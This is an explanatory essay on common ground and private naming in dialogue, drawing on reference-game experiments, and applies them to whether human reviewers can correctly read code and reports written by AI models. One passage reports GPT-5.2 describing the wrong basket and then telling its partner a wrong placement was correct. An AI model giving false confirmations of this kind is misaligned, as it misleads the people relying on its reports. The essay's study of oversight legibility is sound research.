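# Common ground and whether people can still read what AI writes for them to check

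## What is common ground, and what has it to do with checking AI-written work?

Common ground is what two or more people know, and know that they share, so they can leave it unsaid. Two engineers who have spent a week on the same fault can call it "the Tuesday bug" and understand each other. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people build common ground in conversation and how they settle on names for things as they talk. These names work for the people who settled on them, but a newcomer may not understand them, or may think they are clear and take them to mean something else.

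It is a problem when people checking an AI system's work misread it but feel sure they understood it, and there is now a great deal of such work to check. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, has said that Claude writes most of the company's code. The share is probably lower at firms that do not develop the model. But wherever people review code instead of writing it, they depend on names they did not choose. The names and phrasing that AI systems use may also change over time, which is called drift. Drift can be harmless, but it matters here if readers stop understanding the names correctly.

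### A name that reads well and misleads

An artifact, in what follows, is a finished piece of work that others must read, such as code, a description of a code change, or a report. An overseer is a person who must judge an AI system's work from what it has written: a code reviewer, say, or an investigator. Suppose a model hands a reviewer these two lines:

```python
for account in active_accounts(db):
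    send_renewal_notice(account)
```

`active_accounts` is an identifier, a name that the programmer (here the model) picks for a variable, function, parameter or class. The reviewer takes "active" to mean that the customer has used the account recently, so the lines seem sensible and the reviewer approves them. But the function, which is in another file, returns every account that nobody has closed, including some that have been idle for six years. This is a misreading, a wrong understanding that the reader does not notice. If the model had called the function `acct_f2`, the reviewer would have known that they understood less and would probably have opened the other file, so the less descriptive name is safer for an overseer.

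Legibility is how reliably and quickly the intended readers understand what an artifact says or does. It is separate from truthfulness. If the model had added a comment saying that the notice goes only to customers who logged in this month, every reviewer would have understood the comment at once, but it would have been false. The name `active_accounts` is accurate under the function's own definition of "active". A model's private reasoning text, which it generates on the way to an answer, is distinct from the artifacts it hands over.

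The words "and know that they share" in the definition of common ground matter. Knutsen and Le Bigot, in *The influence of conceptual (mis)match on collaborative referring in dialogue*, illustrate them with an abstract picture that two people both happen to see as a hammer. Before the two have talked, they share a belief without knowing that they share it. Once one of them has said "the hammer" and the other has gone along with it, the belief is mutual, and either can rely on it. Logicians define mutual knowledge with a loop: A and B mutually know *p* if and only if *q* holds, where *q* is the condition that both know *p* and both know *q*. The loop expands into an endless series (both know *p*, both know that both know *p*, and so on). Nobody could verify that series step by step, so people must have an easier way to establish mutual knowledge.

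### Twelve figures and a screen

Much of the evidence on how people build common ground comes from reference games, in which one player, the director, describes an item and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. Using such a game in 1964, the psychologists Krauss and Weinheimer found that people who referred to the same figure repeatedly shortened their referring expression, the words they used to identify it, but only if the listener could reply. In 1966 they reported that people shorten their repeated references less when they talk into a tape recorder.

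Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, took up the game and studied what both players said. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same twelve cards, each showing a tangram, a black silhouette made of seven simple shapes. The director's cards lay in a target order, in two rows of six, while the matcher's were in random order. The two could talk as much as they needed until the matcher had put the cards into the director's order. The experimenters then rearranged both sets of cards at random, and the pair played again. The six rounds took about 25 minutes, and only 2% of the placements were wrong.

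In the first round directors used an average of 41 words per figure. In the sixth they used 8. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and the word count dropped most steeply between the first round and the second. Here is how one director referred to one figure:

| Round | The director's words for the figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
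| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

This run is smoother than most, since the director needed only one turn each time. The descriptions get shorter, and their wording also changes. In the first round the director says "a person" and suggests a way of seeing the figure. From the second round on, the director says "the", referring back to a way of seeing it that both players now share. The director stops mentioning the two arms, though they are still on the card. Other pairs saw the same silhouette as a ballerina, or as a person leaning left with a tail. "The ice skater" works very well as a name between these two students, but a stranger with the twelve cards would have to guess which figure it meant.

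The matcher does much to settle how the pair describe the figures. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", the director agreed, and in the next round the director spoke of the guy pointing to the left. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe the procedure as a loop. One player presents a phrase *x*. If the other does not accept it, one of them repairs it to *x′*, expands it to *x + y*, or replaces it with a different phrase *z*. They repeat this until both accept a version. Only 18% of placements in the first round consisted of a plain statement by the director and an "okay" from the matcher, compared with 84% in the last round.

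The descriptions shrank partly because a director needs fewer words when fewer cards remain to tell apart. Within the first round, the description shrank by 4.6 words with each position filled. But it shrank by only 1.0 word per position in the second round and by 0.4 in the sixth, although the cards ran out at the same rate every time. By the sixth round the pairs had names for the cards, and a name takes about as many words with eleven cards on the table as with two.

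Knutsen and Le Bigot had 26 pairs label tangrams privately before they played. Partners whose private labels differed found it harder to agree on one expression for a tangram, and this difficulty continued into the later rounds.

### Understanding well enough for the purpose

Grounding is the exchange of evidence by which partners check that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain that partners aim to meet the grounding criterion, a mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", rather than to reach perfect understanding. How much understanding is sufficient depends on their purpose. In an example from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a man tells a woman where he lives. If she means to find the house, she will press him for details, but if they are making small talk at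 a party, she will let most of it pass.

On this view, the absence of complaint is poor evidence of understanding. Speakers look for positive signs, such as an "uh huh", steady attention, or a next remark that fits what they have just said. These signs can mislead. A listener who carries on signals that she believes she has understood, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that she may be mistaken without realising it. They also describe the pressure on her to let things pass, because if she queries a phrase that the speaker evidently considers adequate, she risks offending him or revealing that she doesn't know something she should. Code reviewers presumably feel the same pressure.

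The same researchers explain the untidiness of talk by a principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise their combined work from the first attempt at a phrase to its acceptance. Trying "the person ice skating that has two arms?" on a partner who is present often takes less effort than composing a flawless description alone. The trade-off is different in writing. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them, including that the partners can see and hear each other and that words arrive as the speaker produces them. Letters and email have only the other two: the reader can go back over the text, and the writer can revise it before sending. A repair takes a great deal of effort when the reader has to initiate it, so writers have reason to prevent problems in advance. The text also remains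 afterwards, so even a third party can review it.

Code and reports are like letters in this respect. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that a writer has a weaker, "distant" responsibility to make sure that readers should have been able to understand, without being able to find out whether they did. A reviewer today can ask the model that wrote the code and get an answer in seconds, so clarification is easier to get than it was by post in 1991. But a reviewer who misreads the code doesn't realize there is anything to ask.

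In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) found that even partners who talk freely can misread each other in this way. Pairs of players in separate rooms moved markers through a maze in a computer game. Neither could see the other's marker, and a player blocked by a gate had to guide the partner onto a particular square to change the gates. Players therefore had to describe positions, which they did 1,396 times over 56 games. They traced a route from a corner, counted along a chosen line, named a shape in the maze, or gave a grid reference. Partners grew more alike in the kind of description they favoured, with 10 of 20 pairs sharing a favourite in the first game and 19 of 20 in the second. By chance, fewer than a third would have done so.

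Players seldom arranged this explicitly. Garrod and Anderson found that players openly discussed terms in only 15 games, usually late and after some trouble, and the scheme they then agreed on fitted just 59% of their later descriptions. Mostly, each player phrased a description using the same rules they had just used to understand their partner's last one, a habit that Garrod and Anderson call output/input co-ordination. It is quick, and it leads each pair to develop its own meanings for words. One pair might use "row" only for squares in a horizontal line, and another only for squares in a vertical line.

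A player who can make sense of the partner's words assumes that the partner is using the same scheme, and the assumption may be false. On a five-by-five grid, with letters one way and numbers the other, the centre is "C 3" whichever corner the count starts from. Two players can therefore agree on C 3 while counting from different corners. They discover the difference when one says "A 1" and the other looks at the wrong corner. The name `active_accounts` can mislead in the same way. If a company's open accounts all happen to be in use, both senses of "active" pick out the same customers, and a test on that company's data would not reveal that the code uses a different sense from the one the reviewer has in mind.

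### Pacts between particular people

Lexical entrainment is the tendency of conversation partners to reuse the same words for the same thing. It is notable because people otherwise often choose different words. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) cites work by Furnas and colleagues on computer commands, in which the probability that two people would produce the same term for the same command was between 7% and 18%. For example, someone who wants to remove a file may try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". In one of the studies that Brennan ran with Clark, people in separate conversations chose the same term for the same common object only about 10% of the time. Terms vary much less within a conversation.

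Brennan and Clark ran three experiments, also published in full in 1996, on why speakers keep using a term once they have it. Pairs who could not see each other lined up matching sets of picture cards. The four cards that mattered showed a shoe, a dog, a car and a fish. At first each was the only one of its kind, so "the fish" was enough. Then the experimenters brought in a set with more shoes, dogs, cars and fish, and players had to say something like "the rainbow fish". Finally the original set came back. A speaker who picks the shortest expression that singles out the card should return to "fish".

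In two of the experiments, when the simple set first returned, speakers kept the longer term from the crowded rounds 46% to 52% of the time, even though they had made about eleven references to other objects in between. The count was strict, treating "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" and "the big red dog with the tongue" as different terms. Speakers were more likely to keep the longer term after four crowded rounds than after one.

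Brennan and Clark explain this as a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to see and name a thing. (A convention is a naming habit shared across a community, though some researchers also use the word for pacts.) The third experiment tested whether the particular partner matters. After four crowded rounds, the speaker went on to the simple set, either with the same partner or with someone who had never matched the cards. Speakers with the same partner kept using the agreed name even though it now gave more detail than anyone needed, while speakers with a newcomer were more likely to switch to the plain word. Brennan suggests that the old partner may act as a memory cue for the old name, or that the newcomer may prompt the speaker to drop it. One speaker began to describe "a fish with different colors", the newcomer said "yeah" before the speaker had finished,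 and after that the pair said "fish".

### Do partners need a model of each other?

Brennan and Clark's explanation assumes that speakers keep some record of what they have agreed with whom. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, think that people can mostly do without one. In their account, the main mechanism is priming, in which hearing a word or sentence pattern makes it easier to produce the same one soon afterwards. Partners prime each other at several levels at once, and alignment at one level promotes alignment at the others, until both have much the same picture of the situation they are discussing. Working out what is in the other person's mind takes more effort, and people do it only when the easier mechanism fails. The maze players fit this description well, since they discussed their terms so little.

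Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, extended the argument to whole communities. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed in 1969 that conventions depend on common knowledge, because each member of a community has to expect the others to follow the convention and to expect the same in return. Barr ran computer simulations of populations whose members lacked this knowledge. The simulated speakers and listeners were "egocentric", adjusting their behaviour based on their own exchanges. They still settled on a shared system, and did so most readily when they used local experience instead of information about the whole population. This shows that a convention can arise without common knowledge. Experiments have to test whether people actually do without it, and Barr cites several in which listeners considered objects that the speaker clearly could not have known about.

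Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that Pickering and Garrod ignore flexible processing that depends on who the partner is. The switch to "fish" with a newcomer gives this objection some support, since a speaker driven by priming alone should go on saying "the rainbow fish" to anybody. But Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, had already set a stricter standard for such experiments, which was to hold the information constant and vary only whether the partners have it in common. The third pact experiment comes close, because speakers in both conditions had the same history with the cards. However, the newcomers also behaved differently from the old partners, and a speaker who drops a long name because somebody has just said "yeah" halfway through it need not be considering what that person knows. Krauss and Weinheimer's tape recorder experiment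 is similarly ambiguous. It counts against the idea that names shorten through the speaker's own repetition alone, but a machine that gives no replies also gives no primes. Priming probably accounts for most routine wording, with replies from the partner correcting it. These experiments leave open how much speakers adjust before any reply has come.

It is also the part that matters most to a new reader. If writers keep track of who shares which pact, a writer who knows that the reader is new should drop the private names and spell things out unasked. If word choice depends on priming and habit, writers will reuse their recent words whoever the reader is, and will return to plainer wording only after some sign of trouble, which the reader of a finished text cannot give. That reader has not been primed either, so he will take "active" to mean whatever it usually means to him. On both accounts,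 an overhearer, who reads an exchange without being able to take part, has less to help him understand it than the partners had. Barr's simulations also suggest that usage spreads through interaction, so a reviewer who regularly exchanges messages with the writers should learn their names for things in time, while one who only receives the results may not.

None of these researchers studied language models, and most of the people they observed were students naming pictures or squares. An AI model that has worked on one task for hours may have its own earlier wording in front of it throughout, which seems likely to reinforce habit, but that is an analogy and needs its own evidence. A direct test would be to tell the writer that the reader is new, allow no replies, and see whether the writer stops using the private names.

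## Why does an outsider understand less than the people who talked?

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, added an overhearer to the tangram game. The matcher and the overhearer tried to pick out the same figures from the same words, but only the matcher could reply to the director. The overhearers made more errors, which suggests that hearing a description is not enough to understand it. Overhearers who listened from the first round did better than those who began at the third, when the players had already shortened their descriptions.

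The latecomers struggled because they had missed the early rounds, but overhearers who had heard everything also did worse than the matchers. Schober and Clark attribute this to the way a director and a matcher work on a description only until the matcher understands it. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes overhearers as merely consuming the product of an understanding that the partners actively construct. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, quote a director who describes someone climbing stairs. The matcher asks whether there is a diamond on the right, on a slant, and when the director says yes, the matcher knows which figure it is. An overhearer may be unsure about something else, such as which way the climber is facing, and nobody asks about that for him.

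Outsiders can still understand a good deal, though. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed strangers typed transcripts from online tangram games, one at a time and out of context, and asked them to choose which of the twelve figures each one described. The strangers were right 62% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Descriptions from the last round were only a little harder to match than those from the first, and the figure being described made more difference than the round. The hardest descriptions tended to be the ones least like what other groups had said. A private name usually keeps some connection with the ordinary meaning of its words, so a stranger can often work it out.

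The same researchers then picked ten games with especially idiosyncratic names and had 196 people read one game each, either in order or shuffled. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice. Having played in the original game more than quadrupled the odds, beyond the benefit of order, and this advantage did not fade in later rounds. The players may have tried harder than the paid readers, which could explain some of the advantage.

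All these experiments count wrong choices, which include both misreadings and guesses that the person knew were guesses. An overseer would want to know how many there were of each. Partial success could make misreadings more likely, because a reader who has correctly worked out the last five names has little reason to doubt their reading of the sixth.

### What speakers do for a new partner

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark studied the speaker, using 96 students in groups of three. In each group, the director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with another, using the same twelve figures. The groups differed in where the second matcher was during the first six rounds. Some sat silently at the director's table, about a metre away, and could see her cards. Others watched her cards and listened by video from the next room, and she knew they were doing so. Others sat two metres behind her,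 where they could hear everything but not see the cards. The rest were in another room doing an unrelated task.

By the end of the first game, all four sets of directors were equally quick, at 44 to 55 seconds a round. This is what happened in the first round with the new partner:

| Where the new partner had been | Time for the round | Director's words per figure | Figures introduced as already familiar |
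|---|---|---|---|
| At the director's table | 70 s | 15 | 86% |
| Watching by video | 128 s | 23 | 50% |
| In the room, unable to see the cards | 217 s | 46 | 18% |
| Elsewhere | 196 s | 30 | 10% |

The last column counts openings such as "the stair climber" or "stair climber", but not ones like "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs". People who had heard the whole game without seeing the cards were no faster than people who had heard nothing, and directors used more words with them. A name like "the stair climber" is little help to someone who has never seen the card it refers to.

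The students at the table and those watching by video had the same information, yet directors relied on shared names much less with the video watchers. The video groups were at a different university from the rest, but their first games took about as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think that silence counts as a sign of understanding only when it comes from someone who has visibly accepted a part in the conversation. The director could see that the student beside her was paying attention, but she could not be sure about the one watching from next door. Her caution may also have been justified, since *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that people who only overhear a conversation miss the memory benefits of taking part.

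These results suggest that speakers adjust before they get any reply. Every director introduced the first figure to the student from her own table with a familiar-sounding name, before he had shown that he knew any of the figures. With complete newcomers, directors nearly always went back to a full description. Replies to the first few figures could have influenced how directors introduced later ones, but on the whole they seem to have kept track of who had been there.

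Directors' earlier practice shortened their descriptions only a little. With a newcomer, they used 30 words per figure in the first round, compared with 41 when they first played the game. After that, the descriptions shrank at about the same rate as before. No director tried the obvious shortcut of describing a figure once and announcing the name she would use for it from then on.

Speakers adjust only partly to a new listener. In the experiments in *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, people named landmarks on a map to two listeners in turn. They pronounced the names less clearly the second time, although the second listener had never heard them. The paper's explanation is that speakers are quickly primed by their own knowledge, while reasoning about what the listener knows is slower and optional. On that view, a speaker can choose different words for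 a stranger and still not pronounce them clearly enough.

### Does a name belong to the people who agreed on it?

Researchers disagree about whether listeners, too, tie a name to a particular partner. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) had people settle on names for objects, such as "the shiny cylinder", with a speaker working for the experimenters. Then that speaker or a new one referred to the object by either the agreed name or a different one, "the silver pipe". Listeners responded to the agreed name equally quickly whoever said it. But they were slower to look at the object when the original speaker switched to "the silver pipe" than when a new speaker used the same words. They apparently expected their original partner to keep to the agreed name unless referring to something else.

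Barr and Keysar (2002), in *Anchoring comprehension in linguistic precedents*, argued that listeners use an established name simply because it is available in memory. In their experiments, such a name helped listeners just as much when they did not share it with the speaker. Metzing and Brennan's result for agreed names fits this well, so the case for partner-specific memory depends on what happens when a partner stops using the name. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, still describe the role of common ground in moment-by-moment understanding as controversial.

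Pacts also depend on what the partners are doing. In *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) gave nine pairs of students the pieces of a toy animal. The partners first picked the pieces out of a bin without knowing what they were for, then put the animal together. A piece they had agreed to call "the wrench" in the first phase often became "the leg" in the second, without discussion. On 16 occasions the piece turned out not to fit as a leg, and each time the pair immediately went back to the earlier name.

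The change of name didn't confuse the partners, who knew they were now building a lion. But someone reading a transcript might well think the wrench and the leg were two different pieces, particularly if readers expect one writer to stick to one name, as Metzing and Brennan's listeners did. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) might similarly call a record a "request" while tracing a fault and a "job" while writing the fix. Each name would suit its purpose, but a reviewer reading both documents could look for two records when there is only one.

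### Writing for a reader who is not there

Audience design means fitting one's words to the people who will receive them. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, point out that listeners can often settle on one meaning only by assuming that the speaker chose the words to make that possible. This assumption is reasonable for the intended listener, but it can mislead anyone else. For example, a reviewer who reads "the active accounts" in a note an agent wrote for itself will probably take the phrase in its most obvious sense, as though the agent had chosen it for a reviewer.

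Fussell and Krauss (1989) asked people to describe abstract figures, either for their own later use or for somebody else. People wrote less when writing for themselves and relied more on private associations. Other readers identified fewer figures from these descriptions than from the ones written for others, although the writers could identify the figures very well from their own notes.

Even writers who have a reader in mind tend to think they are clearer than they are. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students emailed a mixture of sarcastic and serious statements. The senders expected readers to tell the two apart more often than the readers did. A sender hears the sarcastic tone in her head as she types and has trouble imagining the sentence without it.

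Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much understanding can suffer when listeners cannot reply. A director had to explain how to build a Lego model of six to eight blocks. In one condition, the director and the builder talked freely, but the director could not see the builder's blocks. In another, the director recorded the instructions for a builder who would hear them a week later. Directors could study the model as long as they liked before recording, and builders could stop and rewind the tape, which they did nearly eight times per model.

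Mistakes appeared in 5% of the models when the partners could talk and in 39% when the builder worked from recorded instructions. The most accurate of the ten recorded pairs did only as well as the least accurate pair who talked, and one recorded pair got every model wrong. Clark and Krych gave that pair's tape to a second builder, who got nine of the ten models wrong, so the instructions seem to have been mainly at fault. These directors left out information the builder needed, even though they knew they were addressing a stranger who wasn't there.

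However, they were students speaking without preparation. Clark and Krych note that reporters and novelists get no immediate replies either, yet readers seem to understand them, apparently because these writers have learned to revise to prevent misunderstanding. Seeing how readers react can help people learn this, according to research on student writers that *It's not just a phase* reviews. But in the word game in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, players who received feedback became no better at choosing clues for their partners.

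Trying a description out on someone before an outsider sees it may also help. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes work by Fox Tree in which people who overheard two speakers discussing abstract shapes understood more than people who overheard one speaker describing them alone. A follow-up traced the benefit to hearing more than one way of seeing each shape. An outsider can therefore understand more from a private conversation between partners than from a monologue, provided he hears the conversation and not just the name they settled on.

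### The questions colleagues used to ask

*The Tower Keeps Rising*, published by the programmer Armin Ronacher in July 2026, applies a similar idea to software teams. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Ronacher argues that a project's shared language is a common understanding, rather than English or Python. It covers what the project's concepts mean, where its boundaries lie, who owns what, and why the system is designed as it is. Teams seldom write this down in one place. Much of it is found in code review, in arguments, and in the experience of explaining a change to somebody else.

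Before agents, Ronacher says, some of this understanding was "maintained by friction". A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage layer usually had to read the code, ask questions, and perhaps talk to another team that depended on that layer. Ronacher grants that much of the delay was waste. But some of it was how programmers passed their understanding to each other and found out whether they still agreed.

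A programmer who had to ask the owner of `active_accounts` about it would probably learn within a minute that "active" only means "not closed". If she gives the job to an agent instead, the agent can read the function and get the change right, but she may never learn what the word means in this project, and the owner won't learn that she misunderstood it. When she later reviews somebody else's change, she will be in much the same position as the overhearer who joined at the third round.

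The experiments make this mechanism plausible, but they don't show that teams are losing their shared language. Ronacher is arguing from experience, and the summary on Ronacher's site refers only to a "possible collapse". Asking colleagues never guaranteed understanding. Garrod and Anderson's maze players could talk freely and still misread each other. A team may also still argue about the design while agents write the code. In their talk *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026) attribute the difficulty to agents producing code faster than teams can understand it.

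### How far is a reviewer like an overhearer?

Whether a reviewer is like an overhearer depends on what they are reading. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* divides overhearers into bystanders, whose presence the speakers know about, and eavesdroppers, who listen in secret or at a later time. An investigator who reads a log of messages between agents is an eavesdropper. But when an agent describes a code change for reviewers, the reviewer is the addressee. The comparison with Schober and Clark's overhearers is then much weaker, and Clark and Krych's recorded instructions are a better model. Identifiers fall in between, because the agent chooses them while it works but every later reader has to rely on them.

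Reviewers also have advantages that the people in these experiments lacked. They can open the other file and run the code, whereas the Lego builder never saw the model he was copying. A reviewer with the whole codebase is closer to the student who watched the director's cards by video, and one who reads only a summary is closer to the student who sat behind her and could not see them. Programmers also share much of their vocabulary. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* calls this kind of shared knowledge communal common ground. Two people who each believe that they are both paediatricians can take paediatric practice for granted, even if they have never met. Similarly, a reviewer already knows what a `for` loop is, but she can't tell from general knowledge of programming what "active" means in one company's database.

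The biggest difference is that a reviewer can often question the agent afterwards. The gap between 5% and 39% in the Lego experiment suggests that being able to ask helps a great deal. But those builders asked while they worked. When the director could not see the blocks, pairs spent about a fifth of their time on one model checking that each block was in the right place. A reviewer who has just read 600 lines will naturally ask about the ones that seemed unclear. She would catch more misreadings by telling the agent what she thinks the code does, including the parts that seemed obvious, and letting it correct her.

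Nobody in these experiments could question the director after the game, so we can't tell from them how well this would work. It may also depend on what information the agent still has. If the original session has ended, the reviewer may be talking to an agent in a new session that has only the finished files, and it would have to work out what "active" means from the same text she is reading.

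## Do AI models and people settle on shared names with each other?

So far, people and AI models have mostly failed to settle on shared names, though the reasons are in dispute. A reviewer who works with the same model every day might hope to build common ground with it, with each adopting the other's names for things until "active" meant the same to both. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether this happens by giving models that can read images a part in the reference games that psychologists use with people.

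### Fifty descriptions

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, where "conventions" means conceptual pacts, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of pair: two people, two copies of OpenAI's model GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. Each pair had ten tangrams and 50 turns, and every figure came up five times, once in each block of ten turns. On each turn, the director typed one description and the matcher picked a figure without replying. Both then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles for the next turn. The 109 participants were students, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 had the same instructions as the students, plus notes on formatting its answers.

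| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The human pairs behaved as human pairs have in studies since the 1960s. The two copies of GPT-5 began badly, so a model does not automatically understand descriptions written by its own copy. But they reached 86% in the second block while barely shortening their descriptions. Jones and colleagues point out that a model has access to every earlier word and no inherent reason to be brief, whereas writing takes effort for a person.

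Mixed pairs improved about as steadily as human pairs, but they started so low that they still got about three figures in ten wrong in the last block. Part of the reason may be how the two partners described the figures. An analogical description compares the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while a geometric one lists shapes and positions. Human pairs' descriptions were 68% analogical and 12% geometric. AI pairs' descriptions were 5% analogical and 38% geometric, and most of the rest mixed the two. (GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, sorted the descriptions, so these shares are approximate.) An analogy is easy to shorten because "the ice skater" still identifies the figure after the details about arms and legs are dropped. A list of triangles has no obvious short form, and half of it may fit several figures.

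In the mixed games, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which probably made short names less likely to emerge.

The researchers also compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. When the earlier one had led to a correct choice, the next one usually resembled it more closely. This was true when a person directed another person or GPT-5, and when GPT-5 directed its copy, but not reliably when GPT-5 directed a person. If the same happened at work, a reviewer who had understood "open accounts" last week could not count on seeing the phrase again. But the analysis was exploratory, and failing to find an effect in one arrangement is weaker evidence than a tested difference between that arrangement and the others.

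### A humanlike style

In a second experiment, with 142 people, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 was only writing in the wrong style. They told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They had adjusted the prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until the length of the descriptions followed the human pattern. A figure might be described at first as a "leaping dancer" with a diamond head, a raised arm and a tiny foot, and by the end as just "leaping dancer".

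With the prompt, messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and just over half were analogical. GPT-5 also stayed closer to descriptions that had worked. Of the people who played with this version, 59% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% of those who played with the ordinary version and 84% of those who played with a person. But accuracy rose only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 using the same prompt were both brief and accurate.

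Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a similar way of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two people have this, and so do two copies of one model. In Knutsen and Le Bigot's experiment, the tangram players whose private labels differed had a milder form of the same problem. This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the students and GPT-5 to label the figures separately first, which would have tested it. GPT-5 may also be poor at recognizing tangrams, in a way that its copy shares.

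Either way, the second experiment suggests that style is a poor guide to legibility. The humanlike prompt made the descriptions look much more like something a person would write, but the pairs understood each other only a little better.

### When the model describes and a person has to understand

The accuracy figures for mixed pairs in these experiments combine turns when the model wrote with turns when the person wrote. The turns when the model wrote matter more to a reviewer, because she mostly reads. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the roles fixed, so we can separate the two. One of the researchers, Susan Brennan, had worked on the original experiments on conceptual pacts.

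The game resembled Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's, but used 12 photographs of baskets instead of tangrams, and the matcher had to find them among 18. The two players could type to each other as much as they liked. They played four rounds and saw the results after each. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so it answered quickly. The people came from a paid research platform and knew their partner might be an AI.

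| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | up 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | down 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | down 15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | no clear change |

A fall of 15.3 points a round adds up to about 46 points by the fourth round, which would leave accuracy at around 40%. In the first round, people understood GPT-5.2's descriptions at least as well as they understood other people's, but they understood them less well when GPT-5.2 had to describe the same baskets again.

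Some of GPT-5.2's later descriptions were wrong. It sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. In one game the target was a brown bucket-shaped basket with a thin band under the rim, and the matcher found it in the first two rounds after asking several questions. In the third round GPT-5.2 instead described a basket with a cat's head on the lid. In the fourth it described one that the matcher had already placed, and when he told it so, it replied that this was correct.

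No reader could have got those right, because the descriptions are false, not illegible. A fall in accuracy caused by false descriptions is not evidence about names. Zeng and colleagues had not yet gone through all the transcripts to count them, so it is unknown how much of the fall they explain.

The wording also changed more than it needed to. When people directed other people, more than half of the content words in a description came from the previous round's description of the same basket. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the share was similar in the second round but dropped quickly in the third and fourth. A new description of an old basket can mislead even if it is accurate. A matcher who expects a partner to keep to one name, as Metzing and Brennan's listeners apparently did, might well think the new words refer to one of the other 17 baskets.

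Zeng and colleagues noticed that some matchers asked questions early on and then stopped, apparently because they had decided the director wasn't very good at answering. Matchers rated how much the collaboration had improved at 2.1 out of 5 when the director was GPT-5.2, and 4.9 when it was a person.

When a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy never improved, and the pairs needed more words and turns than any other pairs. GPT-5.2 constantly asked for confirmation. One director was describing a rabbit-shaped basket, and GPT-5.2 kept asking whether it had little feet. When the director started mentioning the feet, GPT-5.2 brought up the red eyes again, which the director had stopped mentioning.

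In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people solved a puzzle with an older model, GPT-4.1. They were more likely to adopt the model's expressions than it was to adopt theirs. This one-sided learning might be enough for a reviewer, who mainly needs to understand the model, as long as the model keeps using the words she has learned.

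### Why did the AI pairs do well in one study and badly in the other?

Two copies of GPT-5 rose to 99% in the tangram game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% in the basket game. Other work is closer to the second result. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Zhao and Conwell tested five models on tangrams and found no improvement comparable to the human pairs' rise from 78% to 96%.

The two studies differed in many ways. The tangram players took turns directing, and they learned after each description which figure the director had meant, while the basket players had to wait until they had placed all twelve. GPT-5 could reason a little before answering, but GPT-5.2 could not. When Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored between 92% and 100% in the last round, but they ran no more than two games at each setting. Free conversation gave the basket players more chances to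 correct a mistake, but it also gave the models well over a thousand words a round to keep track of.

In June, researchers from both teams tried to settle the matter together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 basket games, each between copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. In half the games they used a mild prompt, asking the models to be concise but informative. In the other half they used a blunt prompt, adapted from the humanlike prompt, demanding the shortest possible descriptions and only a word or two in later rounds. With the mild prompt, both models stayed wordy, with GPT-5.2 using 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 using 710. With the blunt prompt, GPT-5.5 used about a quarter as many words. It settled on labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and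 its pairs placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round.

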